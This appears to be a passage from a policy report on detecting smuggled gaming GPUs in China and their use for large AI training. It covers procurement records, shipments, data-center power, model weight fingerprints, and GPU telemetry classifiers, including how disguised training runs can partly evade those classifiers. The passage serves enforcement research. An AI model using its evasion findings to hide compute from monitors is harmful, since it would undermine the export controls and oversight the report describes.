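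Investigators in the three prosecutions relied mostly on payments, addresses, tips and visits, and none of the cases is known to have started with a serial number. For gaming cards, an agency would probably do best to begin with payments. In both California cases, the company that paid for the goods was different from the company that received them. This also happens in lawful trade, because many multinationals pay through a central office, so a mismatch is only a reason to look further.

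The sample is also biased toward expensive servers. The $7.6 million that bought 27 of them would buy more than a thousand RTX 5090s at $7,000 each, but cards sold one by one through ordinary shops leave no suspicious invoice or warehouse full of pallets. Enforcement also lags behind the shipments. Agents reached the Texas network after about seven months of shipments, but nearly three years passed between the first alleged ALX export and the arrests.

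### The burden on ordinary buyers

Checking a buyer at the counter takes only a few minutes, but nearly all buyers are innocent. If US shops sold 200,000 RTX 5090s in a year and 2,000 of them ended up in China, the shops would collect 99 declarations from honest buyers for each one from a buyer whose card left the country. They would also have to store 200,000 driver's license scans, which would attract thieves.

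The promise can cause problems even for buyers who keep it. TechSpot asks what happens if the buyer sells the PC years later and the next owner sends it abroad, or if someone steals it. Two Reddit users said that Micro Center refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. If that is store policy, a customer whose card has broken can't buy a replacement there, and a small studio can't buy two.

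Limiting repeat purchases probably prevents more stockpiling than requiring buyers to sign a promise. A buyer who wants 18,400 cards can sign the same false statement repeatedly, but would need 18,400 people under a limit of one card per person. The limit works only if it applies across shops, and each chain has records of only its own customers. A shared list of purchasers would solve this, but it would also create a national record of who owns a gaming PC.

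Higher prices already give buyers less reason to use RTX 5090s for large AI training. At $7,000 each, 18,400 cards cost about $129 million, 3.5 times their launch price. Matching the training speed of one H100 takes 4.7 RTX 5090s, which now cost about $33,000, roughly the price of an H100.

The burden would be far lighter, and almost no gamers would be affected, if shops asked for a declaration and recorded serial numbers only when someone bought, say, five or more cards in a year. A smuggler could stay under the limit by using many buyers, but would have to recruit, pay and trust several thousand people, any of whom could go to the police.

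## Identifying buyers and their uses from public evidence

Company records seldom identify a card's owner in China. To learn who has the cards and what they use them for, researchers therefore turn to public evidence such as purchase notices, advertisements, research papers and buildings.

### Procurement notices

Chinese universities, research institutes and government bodies have to advertise many of their purchases. In a tender, the buyer lists the goods it wants, and usually the quantity, the maximum price and the purpose. An award notice later names the supplier and the final price.

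C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for an August 2024 New York Times investigation. It searched for restricted Nvidia chips and servers that would contain them, and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Some buyers in the documents were on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that face extra license requirements. The others were large universities and research labs.

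Searching for product names misses purchases listed under other descriptions. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records. In those records, American chips were frequently disguised as parts of "domestic" Chinese servers.

The technical specifications in a tender can reveal which chip a buyer wants. The website Live in the Future summarizes a Jamestown Foundation investigation of tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. Several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Nvidia's H200 had that much memory, but no Chinese chip did at the time.

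### Joining tenders, ownership and shipments

A tender identifies the buyer, and researchers can then look up the buyer and its supplier in company registers to find out who owns them. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 fact sheet, describes a case in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, bought four A100s from Unigroup Guoxin. Corporate records indicate that this supplier belongs to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate. The supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor, so the chips probably passed through at least one other company first.

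Shipment records can suggest how such chips arrived. In the 2024 investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan. The same company sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. In a September follow-up, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That average could cover one server with eight H100s or about 130 RTX 5090s at their launch price, so an analyst can tell which was shipped only from the product description.

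The September report also examined the owners of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found that some of the owners may have ties to China. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed was once part of a Chinese gaming company's business and was called 7Road International.

Researchers match tenders to shipment records mainly by company name, because these documents rarely include serial numbers. If the supplier in a tender has the same owner as the recipient of a shipment, the chips may have come from that shipment. But the supplier could also have filled the order from old stock and sold the new chips to someone else.

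It is often impossible to tell whether a sale broke the law, because the seller may have bought the chips before the rules changed. Baptista, Potkin and Cherney (2024), in the Reuters article *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, reviewed hundreds of tenders and found ten Chinese entities that had acquired advanced Nvidia chips after BIS tightened its rules in late 2023. Reuters could not determine whether the 11 sellers had bought the chips before then. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available earlier and that the tenders did not indicate any violation by its partners. An older study, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, identified 97 AI chips sold to the Chinese military and concluded that probably none of them would have needed a license under the rules of the time.

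Counts from different investigations are also hard to compare. The Wire China counted a contract only if the buyer was on the Entity List, belonged to a sanctioned defense contractor, or had its name removed from the record. This leaves out universities that do defense work but are not on the list, whereas C4ADS includes universities with indirect defense ties.

Procurement notices are a poor guide to the total number of chips, because private companies do not have to publish such notices. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, or about a hundred a year at that rate. Epoch AI estimated that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

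### Which findings concern gaming cards

Nearly all of this evidence is about data-center GPUs. The 56 chips averaged about $30,000 each, far more than a gaming card. Costello names the A100, H100, A800 and H800. News headlines are often less specific. For example, Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) relays a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities had bought "restricted" chips, a term that could cover an RTX 4090 as well as an H200.

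Three published records name gaming cards explicitly:

| Buyer | Gaming cards | Other hardware | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Maritime University | 10 RTX 4090s | 2 A800s | No supplier chosen yet |
| National Supercomputing Center in Jinan | RTX 5090s, "one batch" | Nvidia DGX Spark desktop AI computers | Number and version of the cards |
| Urumqi Jiangsuan, in Xinjiang | 12,000 RTX 4090s | More than 8,000 H200s and 4,500 Huawei servers | Whether anyone installed them |

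The Jinan center has been on the Entity List since 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found that the center awarded a contract for AI workstations (DGX Sparks) and graphics cards in June 2026. The contract was worth 148,500 yuan, or about $22,000. That would buy 11 RTX 5090s at their launch price, or three at the US price of October 2026. The money also had to cover the workstations, so the center got at most ten cards.

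Radio Free Asia could not confirm whether these were standard RTX 5090s or the slower RTX 5090 D. A company in China can generally buy the slower card without a US license, but according to Radio Free Asia the Jinan center cannot, because of its listing.

### A worked example from Shanghai Maritime University

Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800 data-center GPUs and ten RTX 4090s, with the stated purpose of controlling a container terminal remotely. C4ADS found the tender among documents from the second half of 2025 and early January 2026, before the university had awarded the contract.

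The buyer's identity is the firmest part of the evidence, since the university published the tender itself. The tender also shows that the university wanted these particular cards, but not that any supplier could deliver them. Without an award notice, there is no supplier to look up in the company registers and no way to search for a matching shipment.

The university described the purpose itself, so a monitor should check it against the hardware. In a remotely controlled terminal, staff in an office operate cranes by video, and software may read container numbers or warn of obstacles. Trainees may practice on a 3D simulator of the terminal. RTX 4090s suit all of these tasks. The A800s have no display outputs and are better suited to training small image-recognition models or serving them to many users. The hardware is therefore consistent with the stated purpose, though it would suit many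 other laboratories too.

C4ADS also looked at who else might benefit. The university has supplied the Marine Design and Research Institute of China, which is ultimately owned by the state shipbuilding and defense company CSSC. This would be relevant if BIS had to decide on a license, but it is weak evidence about the ten cards, because a maritime university would be expected to work with the country's largest shipbuilder on civilian projects as well.

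The cards may have entered China legally. According to a timeline by Burke and Benson, Nvidia created the A800 for China in 2022 and BIS restricted it in October 2023, so suppliers had about a year to import it. The RTX 4090 was also on sale for about a year before the October 2023 rules. A supplier might also offer the RTX 4090 D, a slower version that Nvidia launched for China in December 2023.

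Ten cards are far too few for large training. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured, ten RTX 4090s would perform about 10²² FLOP in 100 days, a thousandth of what a GPT-4-class model took. An A800 does the same arithmetic as an A100, which did the work of 1.9 RTX 4090s in their tests, so the two A800s would add almost 40 percent. All 12 GPUs together would need about 200 years:

10²⁵ ÷ (13.8 × 116 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 billion seconds

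Memory would limit the project sooner. The ten cards have 240 GB in total, which would hold the values needed to fully train a 15-billion-parameter model but leave no room for activations.

Ten cards are enough to fine-tune and run small models. NVIDIA publishes benchmarks for fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on a single RTX 5090, so a laboratory might buy ten cards to give ten researchers one each.

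The tender is thus evidence of probable small-scale AI use by a named buyer. A monitor could follow up by looking for the award notice, repeated orders from the same university, and papers in which its researchers describe their hardware.

### Rebuilt cards

Most top gaming cards have large open fans that blow hot air into the computer's case, so eight of them side by side in a server would heat each other. A blower-style cooler draws air along the card and pushes it out at the end. It is also usually thinner, so more cards fit in one machine. A headline in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Blackwell* indicates that unofficial versions of the RTX 5090 with such coolers are on the market.

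Added memory is the other common change. For Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They met independent repairers who salvage GPU chips from dead boards and use them to build cards with more memory than any version Nvidia sells. Gamers Nexus describes them as ordinary repair shops that sometimes work on export-controlled GPUs.

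Cards rebuilt with more memory are also easy to spot in documents. Nvidia sold the RTX 4090 only with 24 GB, so an advertisement or tender for one with 48 GB almost certainly refers to a rebuilt card.

Games rarely need that much memory, so AI is a likely reason for adding it. But the owner may only want to run a larger model on a single card. Film and animation studios also want dense servers and enough memory to render complicated scenes. A blower cooler is better evidence that a card is going into a server, and added memory is better evidence of AI use. Neither shows how many cards work together, and there is no public count of the cards the workshops rebuild.

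### Bulk orders and multi-card servers

The public evidence for bulk orders of RTX 5090s is thin. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* describes shrink-wrapped pallets of MSI and Gigabyte cards, based on a single Reddit post. The boxes lacked the "v2" label of the version made for China. Zuhair thinks most of the cards would go to AI, but infers this from the cards' memory and general demand. IAPS also cited reports in 2024 that Chinese resellers were stockpiling gaming cards, which shows that the resellers expected buyers but not who they were.

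A pallet holds perhaps 150 boxed RTX 5090s, so the 18,400 in the standard example would fill more than a hundred. Distributors ship everything by the pallet, including cards for shops. Several kinds of customer could also place a large order without training anything:

- Internet cafés buy cards in quantity, but at more than $7,000 each, few would choose the RTX 5090.
- Rendering studios may buy hundreds of top cards and keep them busy day and night.
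- Cryptocurrency miners used to buy gaming cards by the thousand. This explanation has become much less likely, because China banned mining in 2021 and Ethereum, the main currency that people mined on graphics cards, ended mining in 2022.
- Companies may run finished AI models on their own cards. ScienceToStartup's *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a guide to doing this in small and medium-sized firms.

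The type of machine ordered narrows the buyer's possible uses. An internet café needs one card in each PC, so an order for eight-card servers rules out that use. The servers could still be for rendering, inference, or cloud gaming, in which a company runs games on its servers and streams the picture to players. Sun et al. and Luo et al. both used eight-card servers for training, which shows that such machines can be used this way but not that most owners do so.

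### High-speed networking

Rendering, cloud gaming and most inference consist of many separate jobs, each small enough for one server, so an ordinary network is sufficient. Training one model across hundreds of servers requires fast switches and network adapters. Gamers have no use for this equipment, so buying it is stronger evidence of large-scale training than buying the cards.

Procurement notices sometimes list networking hardware. C4ADS found that Peking University Health Science Centre had awarded a contract for an Nvidia Quantum-2 QM9700 switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server for medical AI. C4ADS notes that US export controls also cover this networking hardware.

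A cluster of 18,400 RTX 5090s in 2,300 servers would need roughly a hundred of these 64-port switches, even with only one connection per server. A hospital that buys a single switch may just want faster storage. An order for dozens of switches alongside thousands of gaming cards would be hard to explain unless the buyer were training a model across the cards, although large scientific simulations and very large models that run across several servers also need fast links. There is no public record of such an order in China.

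### Rental contracts and listings

A buyer can also rent cards, in which case one organization owns the hardware and another uses it. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) carries a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought two H200s and signed five contracts for rented computing power. Two of the contracts, worth about 441,000 yuan each, gave its cybersecurity school seven months' access to servers with eight H200s. The stated uses were fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

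Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids. This contract required the most chips, and a monitor who assumed that every large GPU rental was for AI would have misclassified it.

These contracts are all for data-center GPUs. A public rental listing for RTX 4090s or 5090s would show that somebody had put gaming cards into a data center, but usually not what customers do with them. The useful details are the largest number of cards one customer can rent together and whether a fast network connects them. A platform with 5,000 RTX 4090s that rents out at most eight at a time is serving many small users. Adding up listings can overcount the cards if an owner offers the same ones on several platforms.

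### Hardware named in research papers

The most direct public evidence of use comes from researchers, who often report which GPUs they used, how many and for how long. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* drew on more than 100 tenders and academic papers. In one paper, researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities reported using four H200s to train a model that detects AI-generated images.

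The clearest example for gaming cards is still a paper by Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University. It gives the model, the number of cards (96 RTX 5090s), the running time and the amount of text, which is enough to calculate the total FLOP and more than any tender or photograph provides.

A monitor could search new papers for the names of gaming cards and Chinese institutions, and record the largest cluster reported each year. This would find academic work quickly, but it would probably miss a large run that a company or military institute wanted to keep secret, so the lack of a paper is weak evidence that no such run took place. Some authors may also have rented their cards outside China.

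### What a building reveals

The power and cooling for 18,400 RTX 5090s are hard to hide completely. The cards alone would draw about 10.6 megawatts, and the whole site perhaps 13 to 15.

According to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, Bloomberg used project approvals to identify 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and images to confirm a construction site in the Gobi Desert. The plans called for more than 115,000 H100s and H200s, with about 70 percent of the computing power in a single compound, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. At 700 watts per GPU, that compound would need about 56 megawatts for the GPUs alone, five times as much as the gaming-card cluster.

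Even so, the buildings did not show whether the chips had arrived. Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralized procurement, according to The Decoder.

A satellite image can show new transformers, backup generators and cooling units, and an analyst can estimate a site's power from their number and size. But ten megawatts is ordinary for a data center, and a factory can use as much. If the owner installs the cards in an existing building, the outside may not change at all. The heat from 10.6 megawatts spread over a hectare is about as intense as midday sunlight, but most of it leaves as warm air or water vapor, which heat-sensing satellites detect poorly. Neither kind of image can distinguish RTX 5090s from H200s.

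National or provincial electricity statistics are no help, because in 100 days the cards would use about 25 gigawatt-hours, less than a hundred-thousandth of China's consumption over the same period. The site's own meter would be far more informative, because a training run uses nearly constant power for weeks, while internet cafés are busiest in the evening and inference load tends to rise and fall with its users' day. But a chemical plant, or a rendering studio with enough work, can use power just as steadily. The Chinese grid companies also hold the meter data, and a foreign agency would not normally have access to it.

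On-site inspections can reveal more. In the Megaspeed case, Senator Tom Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center, and that the offices were nearly empty. Bloomberg reporting, cited by Epoch AI, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Boxed chips may just be waiting for installation, but a gap that large needs an explanation. US officials could not simply make the same visit in China.

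Satellite images can therefore help analysts confirm a ten-megawatt site they already suspect from documents, but analysts are unlikely to find one from images alone. A slower run on about 5,000 cards would draw less than 3 megawatts and be even harder to notice.

### Ranking the signs

The table starts with the signs that can be most informative. The third column lists uses other than large training runs that could produce the same sign.

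| Sign | The most it can show | Other explanations | Public evidence on gaming cards in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper that gives the cards, running time and model | Joint training, and its exact scale | Cards rented abroad | 96 RTX 5090s at Tsinghua |
| Fast network linking hundreds of gaming-card servers | Probable joint training at scale | Simulation, very large models in use | None |
| Steady power use of about 10 megawatts at a site known to hold the cards | A data center large enough for joint training | Rendering, inference, mining | None |
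| Servers with eight cards each | Use in a data center | Rendering, cloud gaming, inference | Small clusters in papers |
| Rental listing | Use in a data center | Rendering, inference, simulation | The documented contracts are for data-center GPUs |
| Blower-style cooler | Probable use in a server | Rendering, inference | Unofficial RTX 5090s on sale |
| Stated purpose in a tender | AI use of some kind | A vague or false description | Shanghai and Jinan |
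| Added memory | Probable AI use of some kind | Rendering, inference | Workshops that rebuild cards |
| Bulk order | Trade in cards | Cafés, PC builders, resale | Pallets in one Reddit post |

Even a fairly good sign can produce many false alarms, because few organizations train large models. Suppose that 1,000 organizations in China each own more than 500 top gaming cards, and that one of them trains a large model. If 10 percent of the others have eight-card servers, checking for those servers would flag about 100 innocent owners along with the right one. If 5 percent of those 100 also have a fast network, checking for both signs would leave about five innocent owners, few enough to investigate individually. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

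The signs also have to belong to the same owner. Pallets in Shenzhen, a switch in Beijing and a new data center in Xinjiang count as separate events unless a company, an address or a payment connects them.

### Public cases of large training

No public case shows anyone in China training a large model on gaming cards. The Tsinghua run is well documented but far too small to qualify, and Urumqi Jiangsuan's tender is the only case on a large enough scale. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured, 12,000 RTX 4090s would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 83 days and draw 5.4 megawatts.

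But the Reuters review describes the June 2025 Urumqi tender as the outline of a plan. Even if the owner built everything, the 8,000 H200s would have about four times the 16-bit training speed of all the RTX 4090s combined. The owner would most likely train on the H200s and use the gaming cards for inference or rendering, or rent them out. Orders for a fast network among the RTX 4090 servers would suggest otherwise.

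Published models can also contain evidence of which GPU was used to create them. Before training, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers. A GPU divides this work among thousands of parallel threads. The number of threads depends on how many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, the chip has, so chips with different numbers of them put the same values in different places. Traces of the original pattern can survive training, and researchers can try many combinations of the generator's starting number and the chip's multiprocessor count until one reproduces those traces.

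Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* applied this method in November 2026. Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's latest data-center GPUs, which have 148 or 152 processing units. The newest models with readable results from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the H100's generation. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The RTX 5090 has 170 of these units, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, so a model started on that card should leave a different pattern.

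Unemployment Labs calculated that each run it could estimate took roughly 500 to 3,000 data-center GPUs for two to three months. Developers who can get data-center GPUs have little need for gaming cards.

The match identifies the chip that created the starting values, but Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that a developer could start a model on one system and train it on another. The match also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in some models, such as LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on other chips. The method cannot be used on models whose weights are secret, which would probably include any made for the military.

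The Tsinghua model would be a good test case, because its developers say they trained it on RTX 5090s. If the method detected their use, a monitor could check every large Chinese model for signs of training on gaming cards soon after its release, without visiting a data center or obtaining customs records.

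## Detecting training from a card's own readings

A card's readings could reveal training while it is still going on, whereas a fingerprint in a model's weights becomes available only when the developer releases the model. Nvidia's cards continuously measure their power draw, temperature, memory use and other quantities, and software on the same computer can read these measurements. In 2026, several research groups tested whether they could tell from this telemetry what kind of work a card is doing.

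### Why training leaves a physical trace

Inference consists almost entirely of forward passes, in which the GPU multiplies each layer's inputs, X, by its parameters, W:

outputs = X × W

Training adds a backward pass to work out the adjustments. Let G be the matrix that describes how the error changes with the layer's outputs. The GPU now needs two more multiplications of the same size, one for the adjustments to this layer's parameters and one for the G of the layer before it (a raised T means that rows and columns swap places):

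adjustments = Xᵀ × G

G for the previous layer = G × Wᵀ

The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running a finished model on it. An owner can spread this energy use over a longer time but cannot avoid it.

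A single power reading does not show whether a card is training, because a busy card can draw as much power for inference as for training. Rahman and Tajdari tested a similar indicator on an H100, the number of operations per byte of data moved. Of 286 settings that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. The pattern of readings over time is more informative.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded this pattern with a current probe around the power cables of one H200. After the forward and backward passes, the GPU adjusts the parameters in a step called the optimizer update. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the processing cores do less work and the power dips briefly. Inference has no optimizer update, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that this step was the easiest way to recognize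 training.

Training also shows in memory use, because the card stores activations, and in regular bursts of traffic when several cards exchange their adjustments.

The pattern carries over between similar models. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a test developed only on the training of Llama models on a single GPU also detected the training of Qwen models, which come from a different developer. Inference and the training of an image model looked clearly different from these. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary.

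### From nine readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, Nvidia's standard monitoring library, to sample nine readings once a second:

- how busy the processor is, and how busy the memory is
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processing cores and the memory
- the data sent and received through the slot on the main board

Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the card.

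The software cuts the record into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers, called features, from each. Most summarize one reading, such as by its average or spread. Others describe change over time, such as how closely the power matches its level five seconds earlier, or how soon memory use levels off.

A random forest then uses the features to estimate the probability that a window shows training. The forest has 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. To build a tree, the computer takes a random sample of labeled windows and repeatedly picks the test that best separates training from other work, choosing each time from a random dozen or so features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. If about 280 of the 400 trees classify a window as training, the forest gives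 a probability of roughly 70 percent. The user sets the probability that triggers an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more training but also causes more false alarms.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari run two forests in sequence. The first separates AI from other work, and the second separates training from inference. The second ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed so that it does not simply learn what is normal for a particular card.

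### Accuracy on known and unknown cards

The data come from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. The paper reports 162 different workloads, but its breakdown by category adds up to 149.

| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| AI inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
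| Idle card | 34 |
| Miscellaneous | 14 |

Three of the nine models are consumer GPUs: the RTX 4050 for laptops, the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090. The RTX 4090 is not among them.

The forest correctly classified 98.2 percent of windows from runs not used to build it. It flagged 98.9 percent of the windows of AI training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds. In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari excluded one ordinary workload at a time from the data used to build the forest, then tested it on that workload. Average accuracy fell slightly, to 97.6 percent.

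A forest trained on a single consumer card did much worse on other cards. On data-center GPUs its accuracy often fell below 50 percent, which is worse than guessing. Training on many GPU models fixed this for undisguised work. Rahman and Tajdari tested the forest on each of nine models in turn, after training it on the other eight. It scored 100 percent on eight of the nine and at least 99.4 percent on the B200.

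These scores show that the classifier works on unfamiliar cards, so an agency could probably use it on a new gaming card without retraining it. The scores may be somewhat too high, though, because it was probably trained on the same workloads running on the other eight card models. They therefore don't show whether it would work on unfamiliar software.

### Detection rates for disguised training

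Rahman and Tajdari also tested the forest on 20 families of disguised training, retraining it over five rounds. It detected all of the disguised training from families it had been trained on, and its average detection rate for new families was 92.2 percent. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs, but its rate fell below 90 percent for five of the 20 families. The lowest rate was 43 percent, in a test where the evader could examine an earlier version of the classifier, so an agency that relied on such a classifier would have good reason to keep it secret.

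Using their outside probe, Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 99 percent of training under three of four disguises that were absent from the classifier's training data. They detected 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, or at least 98 percent after adding a rule. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. If gaming cards lost as much speed, a disguised run would need about 25,600 to 60,000 RTX 5090s instead of 18,400.

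### Video games and other untested work

Rahman and Tajdari list no video games among their workloads, though the 14 miscellaneous runs, which the paper does not describe, could include a game. The closest listed workloads are the 36 runs of rendering and video processing. The 3.06 percent false-positive rate is therefore not an estimate for games, the main use of these cards.

A game could look like training because it loads a lot of data at the start and may keep the card busy for hours. But the load changes with the scene and drops when the player opens a menu. Only a test can show whether these differences outweigh the similarities.

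Unfamiliar but harmless work can cause very large errors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings from an H200 to test two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One flagged every window of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of prefill but completely missed one disguised training run. A monitor could not have told from either classifier which of these errors to expect.

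Testing games would be fairly cheap. If a laboratory ran 300 randomly chosen games and none caused an alarm, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of games cause one. This is the same formula that gives the number of inspections for a registry. The laboratory would have to repeat the test regularly because new games keep coming out.

### How many alarms would be right

Even if the published error rates held for gamers, most alarms would be false. Suppose a monitor takes one reading from each of a million gaming cards, and 1 percent of them are training a model at the time:

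correct alarms: 10,000 × 0.989 ≈ 9,900

false alarms: 990,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,300

share of alarms that are right: 9,900 ÷ 40,200 ≈ 25%

Only about one alarm in four is right, although the test is 98 percent accurate. There are 99 times as many harmless cards as training cards, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the training does. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97 percent of their alarms were right, but more than half of their test windows came from training. The result depends heavily on that share:

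| Share of cards that are training | Correct alarms per million cards | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, roughly as in the published test | 534,000 | 14,100 | 97% |
| 10% | 98,900 | 27,500 | 78% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 30,300 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 30,600 | 3% |

The test is therefore much more useful in a data center already under suspicion than among the general public. Even many of the correct alarms would not matter to BIS, because they would come from students and hobbyists fine-tuning a small model on one card.

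A stricter threshold would help if it did not miss too much training. At a 1 percent share and with recall unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent for nine in ten alarms to be correct.

### What repeated readings can improve

A monitor that checks a new 30-second window every 15 seconds produces 5,760 results per card per day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, it would falsely flag a harmless card about 176 times a day, so it must combine the results.

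One solution is to raise an alarm only if the test flags the same card on several different days. How well this works depends on what causes the false flags:

| Cause of the false flags | Alarms that are right after one reading | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 25% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 1% of harmless cards always look like training, and the rest is chance | 25% | 49% | 49% |
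| The same harmless cards every time | 25% | 24% | 24% |

A second reading removes 97 percent of the false alarms and hardly any correct alarms if the errors are random. But if a popular game resembles training, its players will set off the test every evening, and more readings will not clear them. The prefill result suggests that such repeated errors are a real danger. Correcting them requires better examples of harmless work or a different kind of evidence.

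Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a more flexible rule for combining readings, which they designed for a power meter at a data center. For each five-minute window, the monitor calculates *p*, the share of known harmless windows that look at least as much like training. It then multiplies a running total by:

1 ÷ (2√*p*)

A suspicious window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and an ordinary one with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 1,000, so five such suspicious windows in a row are enough (5⁵ = 3,125). If the windows are independent, a harmless site has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever causing an alarm, however long monitoring continues. A simulation of 2,000 harmless days produced three false alarms.

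A false-alarm limit of one in a thousand would wrongly flag at most about 990 of 990,000 harmless gaming cards on average, a tenth of the number of cards in training. But the windows of readings from one gamer's card are not independent, because the same person plays the same games on it. Kimpson and colleagues warn that even a real data center's false alarms could be more strongly correlated than those in their simulation, and advise setting the threshold with recordings from the site.

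### From one card to a cluster

Even when the test correctly detects training on one card, it doesn't show what the other cards are doing. It would flag ten thousand cards whether each was fine-tuning a small model for a different owner or all were training one large model together. Rahman and Tajdari ran at most eight GPUs together, and at most two RTX 5090s.

Traffic between cards provides some evidence of training. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognize exchanges over NVLink, although none of the nine readings measures NVLink directly. Gaming cards send all their traffic through the slot on the main board, and two of the readings measure that traffic. They show how much data passed through the slot, but not which card was at the other end.

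The timing of changes in power could be stronger evidence. In most large training runs, all the cards calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange adjustments, so their power rises and falls together. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center in which the cards exchange adjustments about once a second and power falls by about 30 percent each time.

For an RTX 5090, 30 percent of the rated power is about 170 watts. If 18,400 cards at a site change their draw by that much in step, the site's power swings by 18,400 × 170 watts, or about 3.1 megawatts. If they change independently, most of the changes cancel, and the typical swing is √18,400 × 170 watts, or about 23 kilowatts. Thousands of gamers in different homes would therefore not produce a shared pattern of rising and falling power, even if each card looked like it was training.

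In the simulation, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Under the most effective of eight disguises, it missed up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows but caught 87 percent of the runs within a day. On a single real A100, power draw changed by only about 0.4 percent with each training step, so this variation is much clearer in a cluster than on one card.

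The method would need changes for gaming cards. It requires at least two readings a second, and its detection rate fell to about a third at one reading a second, the rate Rahman and Tajdari used. It also searches only for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. The RTX 4090s in Sun and colleagues' test took 5.9 seconds per training step, or 0.17 cycles per second, so a monitor would have to look for slower rhythms as well. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real multi-GPU site, and note that some large batches of inference can have a rhythm similar to that of training.

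A site's power use can set an upper limit on how much computing it has done, which the type of work and its rhythm do not show. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive such a limit for hidden computation in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* A simplified version for gaming cards uses the RTX 5090's peak of 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 575 watts, or about 3.6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10²⁵ FLOP takes at least 7.6 gigawatt-hours, so a site that used much less electricity probably did not complete such a run. The limit is not strict, because cards are often more efficient below full power, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less energy.

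### Whether the readings can be trusted

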